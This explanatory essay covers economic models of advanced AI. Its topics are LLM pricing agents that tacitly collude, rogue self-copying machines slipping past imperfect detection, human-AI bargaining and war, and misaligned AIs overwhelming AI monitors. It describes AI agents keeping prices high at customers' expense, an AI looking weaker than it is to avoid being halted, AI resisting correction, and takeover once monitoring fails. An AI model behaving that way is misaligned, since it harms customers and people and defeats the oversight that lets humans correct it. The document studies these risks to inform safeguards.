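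The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. The first told the agents not to do anything that would undermine profitability, and the second reminded them that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices were above the competitive level under both sets. Under the first set, profits came close to what a monopolist owning both firms would earn, and some prices were higher than a monopolist would choose.

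In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions about profitability. The table gives averages for the last 50 rounds. The third row comes from 12 runs in which they told GPT-4 to prefer earlier profits, which should have strengthened the incentive to undercut a competitor.

| | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.47 | 22.3 |
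| GPT-4, reminded that lower prices sell more | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, also told to prefer earlier profits | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, told to protect profitability | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| One monopolist owning both firms | 1.92 | 33.8 |

The agents seem to have kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. In the plans they wrote for their later selves, they nearly always recommended avoiding price wars when they mentioned them. When Fish and colleagues went back to earlier rounds and replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set prices about 0.04 higher on average. With a sentence about undercutting the competitor, it set them about 0.04 lower.

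*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that older pricing algorithms could also learn to keep prices high, but they often needed long training and competitors could exploit them. Language models need no such training. Fish and colleagues have found the same tendency to keep prices high, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models. When they asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a shopkeeper into collusion, its answer was no, so an honest shopkeeper could easily be misled.

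The experiment had only two sellers, and its simulated customers couldn't organise or bargain. Real customers might have their own agents that could find new suppliers or negotiate as a group. But Hadfield and Koh point out that one company could supply the pricing agents to a whole industry, and would have a reason to sell agents that were good at keeping prices high. They also expect AI to make very large firms easier to run, which could leave customers with fewer sellers.

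The AIs in this experiment were working for firms with human owners, who would receive the extra profit at the expense of other people. If AIs owned the firms, the same behaviour would move money from people to AIs without breaking any property rule.

### The race to build stronger AI

The economist James Miller, who has written a free-market textbook, credits markets with making most people in rich countries wealthier than medieval kings. But he fears that markets are also driving companies to build a superintelligence that will probably kill everyone.

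Miller starts with a noisy bakery, whose neighbours can negotiate with the baker, perhaps for free bread. If the bakery pollutes a whole city, too many people are affected to negotiate, but a government can intervene. Pollution that crosses borders requires governments to agree with each other. Politicians have little reason to prevent harm that is decades away, and even less if experts disagree about whether it will happen. The danger from AI is global, delayed and disputed, while the profits are immediate and could run to trillions of dollars.

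A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival. An employee who resigns may be replaced by someone almost as good. Each can therefore carry on in good conscience, even if all of them would happily accept less money in return for less risk. This justification is weaker for the head of a leading company, who can redirect billions of dollars and might persuade others to follow.

In principle, everyone else could pay a company to stop building a dangerous AI system. Suppose the company expects to make $50 billion from the system, and stopping would cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. If eight billion people would each pay $20 for that reduction, they could offer the company $160 billion. But if a rival built the system instead, they would have paid for nothing. They would have to pay every company that could build it, including some that became interested only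 because of the payments.

Miller suggests letting AI companies agree to slow down, which competition law would normally forbid. He admits that this could make them too powerful. They would also be tempted to cheat. High prices lasted in the experiments by Fish and colleagues because each agent could see what the other charged and respond in the next round. Rivals might be slower to respond to cheating on a slowdown, because a company might hide a research project for months, while it can't hide its prices from customers.

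### Machines that copy themselves

Competition could leave people with nothing even if no company knowingly took a risk and no AI stole anything. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which people own all the firms and electricity. Machines make goods for people and build new machines that run copies of their makers' software. Machines wear out after one period, so the economy needs replacements.

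The amount of electricity is fixed, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. Suppose that *H* machines sharing 100 units of electricity produce

400*H*/(*H* + 100)

units of output, and that one unit can become either one machine or one unit of goods for people.

| Machines | Total output | Needed to replace the machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 133 | 50 | 83 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
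| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People do best with 100 machines. Each machine then uses 1 unit of electricity to produce 2 units of output, one copy of itself and 1 unit of goods. A machine, a unit of goods and a unit of electricity each cost 1. The owner sells the copy and the goods for 2 and pays 2 for the original machine and its electricity, breaking even as firms do under perfect competition.

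Suppose a software error creates a rogue machine that makes 1.1 copies of itself and only 0.9 units of goods. If buyers can see exactly what the software does, they can refuse to pay for the copies. The owner then receives 0.9 for the goods but pays 1 for the electricity. Anyone who runs the machine loses money, so its owner unplugs it and the rogue software dies out.

Being able to see the fault is enough only if it also lowers the price. If buyers paid 1 for each rogue copy, the owner would earn 0.9 + 1.1 = 2, as much as from an ordinary machine, and would keep the rogue running. Ely and Szentes prove that some prices would eliminate the rogues, but not that every market will reach those prices.

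If buyers can't tell the machines apart, rogue copies sell for the full price and get as much electricity as the others. Their number grows by 10% each generation, while ordinary machines only replace themselves. Starting from one in a million, the rogues would catch up with the ordinary machines after about 145 generations. They would keep multiplying until there were 300 machines, which would use everything they made to replace themselves. People would still own all the machines and electricity, but both would be worthless.

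Partial visibility doesn't save people either. Suppose buyers see an estimate of how many copies each machine made, which can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, with small errors more likely than large ones. An ordinary machine's estimate is never above 1.1, so a higher one exposes a rogue. Let *a* be the largest possible error, *h* the number of copies a rogue makes, and *G*(*x*) the probability that the error is no more than *x*. Even if people destroy all the copies made by every rogue they catch, its kind multiplies in each generation by at least

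*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*).

| Copies per rogue machine | Chance of being caught | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 1.02 | 2% | −0.04% |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | −8.1% |

Rogues spread if they are only slightly greedy and die out if they are greedier. Doubling the excess from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the advantage in copying but makes a rogue four times as likely to be caught, so the advantage outweighs the risk when the excess is small enough. Ely and Szentes prove that unless the estimates are perfect, the only stable outcome leaves people with nothing.

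The proof gives no timescale, which depends heavily on how accurate the estimates are. In the example, the rogues that make 1.01 copies would need about 2,800 generations to grow from one in a million to half of all machines. If the estimates were ten times as accurate, the most successful rogues would need about 276,000 generations, assuming people still destroyed the copies of any they caught. People would have plenty of time to notice if a generation took a year, but that long a run would last only about six months if a generation took a minute.

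People could also draw on more information than they have in Ely and Szentes's model. Each buyer there sees a single estimate, but averaging the estimates for 100 machines with the same software would usually reveal an excess of 0.01. Buyers could share their records, and a government might notice that factories were using more electricity and producing fewer goods.

The model also assumes that people can't change the software. If manufacturers installed a checked version on every new machine, a rogue couldn't pass on its fault, however many copies it made. But if they left AIs to both check and install the software, a fault in those AIs could spread in the same way.

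## How large a share would bargaining leave humans as AI grows more capable?

A court can enforce a bargain between a data centre and its neighbours, but there might be no court that could enforce one between humanity and a much stronger AI. The terms would then depend on what each side could do if talks failed. John Nash published the standard theory of such bargains in 1950.

Nash's rule picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points:

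(what humans get − their disagreement point) × (what the AI gets − its disagreement point).

Nash proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. Neither side could do better without the other doing worse, parties in identical positions get the same payoff, the units used to measure each side's payoff don't affect the outcome, and removing an option the parties hadn't chosen doesn't affect it either.

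In the original coalition example, humans could make 10 alone, the two AIs could make 100, and all three could make 112 together. If the AIs bargain as one party, an agreement adds 2. The product of the two sides' gains is largest when they split this equally, so humans receive 11. In the version where the AIs could seize the humans' 10 but lose 3 doing so, humans would have 0 without an agreement and the AIs would have 107. An agreement then adds 5, and humans receive 2.5.

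That 2.5 is more than humans would get by refusing, but much less than the 10 they would have if the AIs didn't exist. Nash's rule doesn't use the 10, which is the humans' no-interaction baseline, and guarantees each side only its disagreement point. Mohseni asks when a peaceful bargain would leave humans better off than they were before AI.

One side may also be more patient, act faster or be better at committing to a position. Economists represent these advantages with a number *p* between 0 and 1, called the AIs' bargaining power. In the coalition example, the AIs would get a fraction *p* of the gains. If *p* were 0.8, they would get 4 of the 5 units of gains in the seizure case and humans would get 1.

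### What an uncaring AI would pay for help

In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, which stands for all the land, energy and materials there are. If humans get a share *x*, their welfare is

1 − e^−*sx*,

where *s* is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and *s* was 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^−1, or about 0.632. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, *s* is 10 and humans can reach 0.632 with a tenth of the resources. The share they need to be as well off as before is then 0.1.

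The AI's capability, *κ*, is how much it produces towards its own goal from one unit of resources when humans help. Its independence, *θ*, is the fraction of that output it could still produce if humans supplied nothing. An AI that keeps everything and does without humans therefore produces *κθ*. If it gives humans a share *x* in return for their help, it produces *κ*(1 − *x*). An AI that doesn't care about humans will pay for help only if *κ*(1 − *x*) is greater than *κθ*, which means that

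*x* < 1 − *θ*.

Humans gain only if *x* is larger than the share they need. Both sides can therefore gain only if the AI's independence is below 1 minus that share. If humans need a share of 0.1, both sides can gain from exchange until the AI is 90% independent.

Humans must also receive enough to sustain their workers, institutions and infrastructure, or their help will stop. If that took 20% of resources, exchange would fail once the AI was 80% independent.

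The AI's capability, *κ*, doesn't by itself affect whether it accepts a bargain. Suppose the AI is 80% independent and humans ask for 15% of resources. If *κ* is 10, the AI gets 8 alone and 8.5 with human help, after giving humans their share. If *κ* is 1,000, it gets 800 alone and 850 with help, so it accepts in both cases. A more capable AI would stop gaining from exchange only if it also needed people less. Mohseni assumes, but doesn't prove, that greater capability reduces this need. If new tasks for people kept appearing, the AI might always depend on them.

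Comparative advantage guarantees only that humans add something. If the AI can produce 95% of its output without humans, they add only 5%, so it won't give them the 10% of resources they need.

### When the AI drives a hard bargain

Even if both sides could gain, they might settle on terms that leave humans worse off than before. Suppose the AI is 50% independent, humans need 10% of resources to match their old welfare, and 5% would be enough to keep them working. If talks failed, humans would lose half of their pre-AI welfare and be left with 0.316. They could lose it in a war, or because the AI outbid them for land and energy. The AI would be willing to give them anything up to 50% of resources. Under Nash's rule, what they get depends on the AI's bargaining power:

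| AI's bargaining power | Human share of resources | Human welfare (0.63 before AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 0.84 |
| 0.75 | 12% | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 0.53 |
| Close to 1 | 5% | 0.39 |

Humans are worse off than they were before AI once AI's bargaining power exceeds about 0.82, even though AI still relies on them for half of its output. When AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it gives humans just enough to keep them working.

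Mohseni tried more than 16,000 combinations of values for the model. In 62% of them, some division of resources would have left both sides better off than they would be without each other. Bargaining with an uncaring AI reached such a division in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges of values that Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities.

Mohseni also follows a hypothetical path on which the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power all rise, along with the harm humans would suffer if talks failed. Because humans on this path need a third of all resources, both sides could gain until the AI was two-thirds independent, but bargaining stops leaving humans better off when the AI is only about one-third independent.

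### Threats and rivals

Humans can get a larger share if they can threaten to destroy some of the AI's output should talks fail. If they could destroy a fraction *γ* of its full output, the AI would be left with *κ*(*θ* − *γ*) after a breakdown, so it would accept any human share below 1 − *θ* + *γ*. If the AI were 95% independent (*θ* = 0.95), humans would have to threaten more than 5% of its full output to get the 10% of resources they need.

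A fixed amount of damage is a smaller threat to a more capable AI. Suppose sabotage would reduce a fully independent AI's output by 2 units. An AI that can produce 10 units might give humans up to 20% of resources to avoid this loss, but one that can produce 100 would give them at most 2%. Salib and Goldstein's proposed system for crippling chip production might remain a more effective threat, because the damage would grow with the AI economy. But Mohseni doesn't count a relationship that rests on threats alone as mutually beneficial, since the AI would be better off if humans didn't exist.

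Competition among AIs can also raise the human share. If several AIs want human help and only one can have it, they will bid until the winner is no better off than the losers, which leaves humans with 1 − *θ*. If the AIs are 50% independent, humans would get 50% of resources instead of the shares in the table. But AIs that are 95% independent won't bid more than 5%, however many there are. Copies of one model, or AIs run by one company, might not bid against each other at all.

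Rivalry among people reduces their share. If an AI needs chips and two countries can make them equally well, each will undercut the other until neither gets more than it would without a deal, however badly the AI needs the chips. For the same reason, workers in Restrepo's model earn no more than the cost of the computing that could replace them. The countries could avoid undercutting each other by selling the chips jointly.

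Whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere might do well while most people don't. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of humanity controls the AI's computing supply. This elite stays better off than before AI until the AI is 92% independent, even if the AI doesn't care about anyone. Everyone else becomes worse off than before AI at a much lower level of independence, unless the AI cares about them a good deal. The gap arises because the example assumes that the majority has less bargaining power than the elite and more to lose from conflict. If the two groups were equal in both respects, the majority too could stay better off than before AI when the AI was 50% independent, even if the AI didn't care about them.

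### How much AI still needs people

An AI that could improve itself without people would be much closer to independence, and AI companies now publish figures on how much of their research AI does. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October 2026 agents working unaided completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

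Agents' success rates vary a lot between kinds of work. Agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents also produce work that looks finished but contains mistakes that people have to correct.

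People still supply most of the important ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one of them credited OpenAI's coding agent with key insights, and another said an idea of their own had worked well only after the agent suggested a change. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. But Infobae also reports OpenAI's warning that some of the rise in success rates may reflect which tasks researchers chose to hand over.

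Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude leads, meaning that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this share was 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led or worked alongside people on more than 90% of the work, but wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

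These percentages don't measure the AI's independence in Mohseni's sense, because people chose the tasks, checked the results and did whatever the agents couldn't. If a project has ten steps and agents complete each one unaided 79% of the time, they will complete all ten without help less than 10% of the time, unless they can notice their own failures and try again. Even an AI that could do all of its own research would need people to build chip factories, mine metals and keep the power on until robots could do those jobs.

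That leaves AI far from independent, but it is quickly becoming less dependent on people for research. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Mohseni recommends tracking both how capable AI is and how much of the labour, chips and power it uses still requires people.

People are also coming to depend on AI. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer to one question was 40% of their team's staff. If people forget how to work without AI, or dismantle the systems they used before, they will have more to lose by refusing its terms.

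### When only care is left

Suppose the AI is now fully independent and humans can do nothing to hurt it. It will leave them resources only if it cares about them. Mohseni gives the AI a weighted average of two aims,

(1 − *α*) × its own goal output + *α* × human welfare,

where *α* is its alignment. An AI with an alignment of 0 cares only about its own goal, and one with an alignment of 1 cares only about humans.

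Let *x* be the share humans need to be as well off as before. Giving it to them costs the AI *κx* of its own output and provides human welfare of 0.632. The AI prefers this to leaving them nothing only if *α* × 0.632 is greater than (1 − *α*) × *κx*. Its alignment must therefore be greater than

*κx*/(*κx* + 0.632).

A more capable AI gives up more by caring for humans, because it could do more with the resources it gives away. The table shows the minimum alignment if humans always need a tenth of resources, and if human productivity grows in step with the AI's capability.

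| AI capability | Minimum alignment if humans need 10% | Share needed if human productivity keeps pace | Minimum alignment in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 10% | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 1% | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.1% | 0.61 |

The minimum stays at 0.61 when productivity keeps pace because *κ* rises as fast as *x* falls. Since *κx* stays at 1, the AI gives up the same amount of output each time. Whether humans need a nearly perfectly aligned AI therefore depends on whether the resources they need shrink as fast as the AI's use for those resources grows.

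These are minimums under any bargaining rule. If the AI also had nearly all the bargaining power, the first figure in the table would be 0.73 instead of 0.61.

The numbers also depend on the units. If we measured human welfare on a scale ten times as large, 0.632 would become 6.32 and 0.61 would become 0.14, but the AI would behave the same way. An alignment of 0.61 therefore doesn't mean that an AI shares 61% of our values. Whatever the units, the minimum approaches 1 if *κx* keeps growing.

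A trained AI might also care about something that only roughly tracks human welfare, such as how satisfied people say they are. Suppose its alignment is 0.9, but the thing it cares about changes only a tenth as much as welfare does. It will then bargain like an AI with an alignment of 0.47, which is lower than any row of the table requires.

### Why today's terms may not last

The commitment problem gets worse if the AI stops needing humans. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* explains how this can lead to war. Like Goldstein's paper with Salib, it considers AIs about as powerful as humans.

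Suppose humans and an AI will divide 100 a year for ten years. Either side can instead start a war that destroys 20% of everything, and the winner takes the rest. Humans would have a 60% chance of winning this year, but a new generation of AI will cut that to 10% from next year.

If humans fight now, they can expect 0.6 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 480. If they keep the peace, the most the AI can give them this year is 100. From next year, the AI could expect the equivalent of 72 a year from a war, so it won't leave them more than 28. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 + 9 × 28 = 352 to humans, so they do better by fighting. An even split for all ten years would give each side 500, which is better for both than the 480 and 320 they can expect from war. But humans can't rely on that split, because the AI will do better by abandoning it next year.

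A gradual shift in power is less dangerous. If the humans' chance of winning fell by 5 percentage points a year, a war next year would be worth 396 to them, only 84 less than a war now. The AI could keep the peace this year by giving them 84 of the 100, and could make a similar offer each year. Goldstein worries that AI might improve in sudden jumps, especially once it does much of the work of improving itself. States have attacked rivals to prevent sudden jumps in power, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981.

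Some of the deals humans would most want could shift the balance of power. If an AI accepts an off switch, it becomes weaker and may have to accept worse terms on everything else. Humans face the same problem if they let the AI improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because even a limited right to self-improvement would shift some power to the AI.

Humans and AIs, like two AIs, could also fight because they disagree about who would win. A country can study its rival's past wars and count its tanks, but nobody has fought an AI, and its score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of whether it would win. Goldstein also expects many people to keep thinking of AIs as obedient tools, which could make human leaders too sure of victory.

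A war might also be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities and civilians because each has its own to protect, but AIs may have neither. Their data centres may also be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, or publishing a list that pairs each human city with a group of computers that humans would attack if AIs attacked that city. More practical suggestions include measuring AI capabilities better and limiting how fast they grow.

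In Mohseni's model, humans can halt the AI's development and keep their current terms instead of going to war. They may do this even when both sides could have gained from continuing, which makes the halt wasteful. Wasteful halts can be more common when the AI cares somewhat about humans, because it gives them better terms now and so they have more to lose. In one example, humans halt wastefully in 65% of possible futures if the AI's alignment is 0, in 86% if it is 0.8, and in none if it is at least 0.998.

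Halting would be much harder than the model suggests, because rival companies would all have to stop. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. People would also need to know when to halt. Mohseni advises against basing that decision on capability alone, because if people stopped every AI that proved highly capable, even a well-meaning one might have a reason to look weaker than it was.

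A binding promise would make a wasteful halt unnecessary. But it would have to constrain an AI that might later outwit its enforcers, and the AI would also negotiate over the promise itself. Mohseni therefore thinks humans should seek such commitments while they can still halt the AI's development.

### Why generous AIs could lose out

Even if developers build an AI that cares about people, a less generous version could replace it. Mohseni assumes that AIs multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. If aligned AIs give humans 10% of their resources and misaligned ones give nothing, the misaligned ones keep more and spread faster.

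Penalties can prevent this. Suppose a misaligned AI loses half of its resources if someone catches it. With a 30% chance of being caught, it loses 15% on average, which is more than aligned AIs give to humans, so it dies out. With a 15% chance, it loses only 7.5% on average, and it spreads. The expected penalty must be at least as large as the share that aligned AIs give to humans. If humans need only 1% of resources, a much smaller penalty is enough.

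If AIs do the monitoring, the chance of being caught depends on how many of them are already misaligned. Let *q* be the chance of catching a misaligned AI when all the others are aligned, *σ* the fraction of its resources that it then loses, and *x* the share that aligned AIs give away. Suppose the chance falls in proportion as misaligned AIs replace honest monitors. The tipping point is then

1 − *x*/(*σq*).

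If *q* is 0.8, *σ* is 0.5 and *x* is 0.1, the tipping point is 75%. Misaligned AIs die out if they make up less than that share of the population and take over if they make up more. If AIs become better at hiding and *q* falls to 0.3, the tipping point is 33%. If *q* falls to 0.2, even a few misaligned AIs can take over. Mohseni therefore recommends using monitors from outside the population they monitor.

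Selection can also work in humans' favour. Developers decide which models to copy and which to retire, and customers can leave an AI that treats them badly. Mohseni counts both as penalties. This kind of selection is more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild, and it could keep AIs friendly as long as people can tell which ones are friendly. Ely and Szentes's rogue machines spread because buyers couldn't tell which machines were friendly.

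AIs that all care about people also face a free-rider problem, because each benefits when another uses its resources to help people. People's welfare is then a public good among the AIs, as clean air is among people. In Mohseni's model, an AI gives nothing until every AI that cares more has given away all it has. The most caring AIs therefore grow most slowly and control less and less. If any AI with resources cares too little, the human share eventually falls to the amount humans need to match their old welfare, or lower.

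This part of the model leaves out economic growth, which could raise the absolute amount humans receive even if their share falls. Suppose two AIs start with equal wealth that earns 10% a year. One reinvests everything, and the other gives half of its return to people. After 50 years, the generous AI owns 9% of their combined wealth, and people's share of the two AIs' income has fallen from 25% to about 4%. But people receive more than 11 times as much as at the start.

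### Could an independent AI still be harmless?

Mohseni's most pessimistic result, that alignment must become nearly perfect, assumes that the AI always has a use for more resources and that this use grows with its capability. An AI that only wanted to run one large laboratory, for example, would not need the whole planet. When Mohseni reran the combinations with goals whose value didn't grow with capability, none required an alignment of 0.9 or more, compared with 42% before, though 63% still required some alignment.

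Supporting humans might also come to take very few resources. AI would then need to be less aligned with humans to support them, as in the table, but an AI that did not care about them at all would gain nothing by giving them even a tiny amount.

Matthew Barnett argues that AIs will have less reason to harm people as they become more able to, because people who run little of the world can't do much to obstruct an AI's plans. Similarly, few of us have any reason to attack hunter-gatherers, who control no government that could obstruct us.

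Mohseni accepts that humans would lose nothing if bargaining broke down, provided the AI could get what it wanted without touching what they had. Their disagreement point would then equal their baseline, so no bargain could leave them worse off than before. But an AI that wants their land or energy can harm them by outbidding them, without attacking anyone. Hunter-gatherers posed little threat to farmers and ranchers, who took most of their land anyway. Barnett expects law and property to protect people, but that protection would have to last after humans lost the power to enforce it.

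Barnett also argues that people who want only a comfortable life would need few resources to satisfy them. Mohseni agrees, but adds that many will also want to be able to correct the AI, which comfort can't replace. Even an AI with limited goals might resist correction, because it could stop the AI from achieving them. The level of care an AI needs to accept correction doesn't rise with its capability, but it does rise with the chance that people will actually correct it, so better oversight requires an AI that is more willing to be corrected.

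Very unequal partnerships can last a long time in nature. Mitochondria, which supply energy to our cells, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. They have survived inside larger cells for more than a billion years, but most of their genes have moved to the host's nucleus, which now largely controls the mitochondria. One single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, lost its mitochondria altogether after acquiring another way to do an essential job they had done. Mohseni concludes that weaker partners last when the stronger one still needs them or controls their reproduction. Humans might survive as pets or livestock do, but few people would count that as staying in the coalition.

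People can be worse off than before AI without being ruined, as Thompson argued about people living under a superintelligence's tax. In the hard-bargain example, even the worst terms left humans with 62% of their pre-AI welfare. Mohseni uses the pre-AI baseline to test the hope that AI will make people better off, and doesn't present it as the right standard for every outcome. The baseline could also be too low, since people might have grown richer without AI.

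How much welfare humans could lose through bargaining depends mainly on how much they would lose if bargaining broke down. If a breakdown would take away 10% of their old welfare, they would accept no bargain that left them with less than 90%. On Mohseni's imagined path, the loss from a breakdown eventually reaches 95%. By then the AI is fully independent, and unless it cares about humans, it has no reason to offer them more than the remaining 5%.
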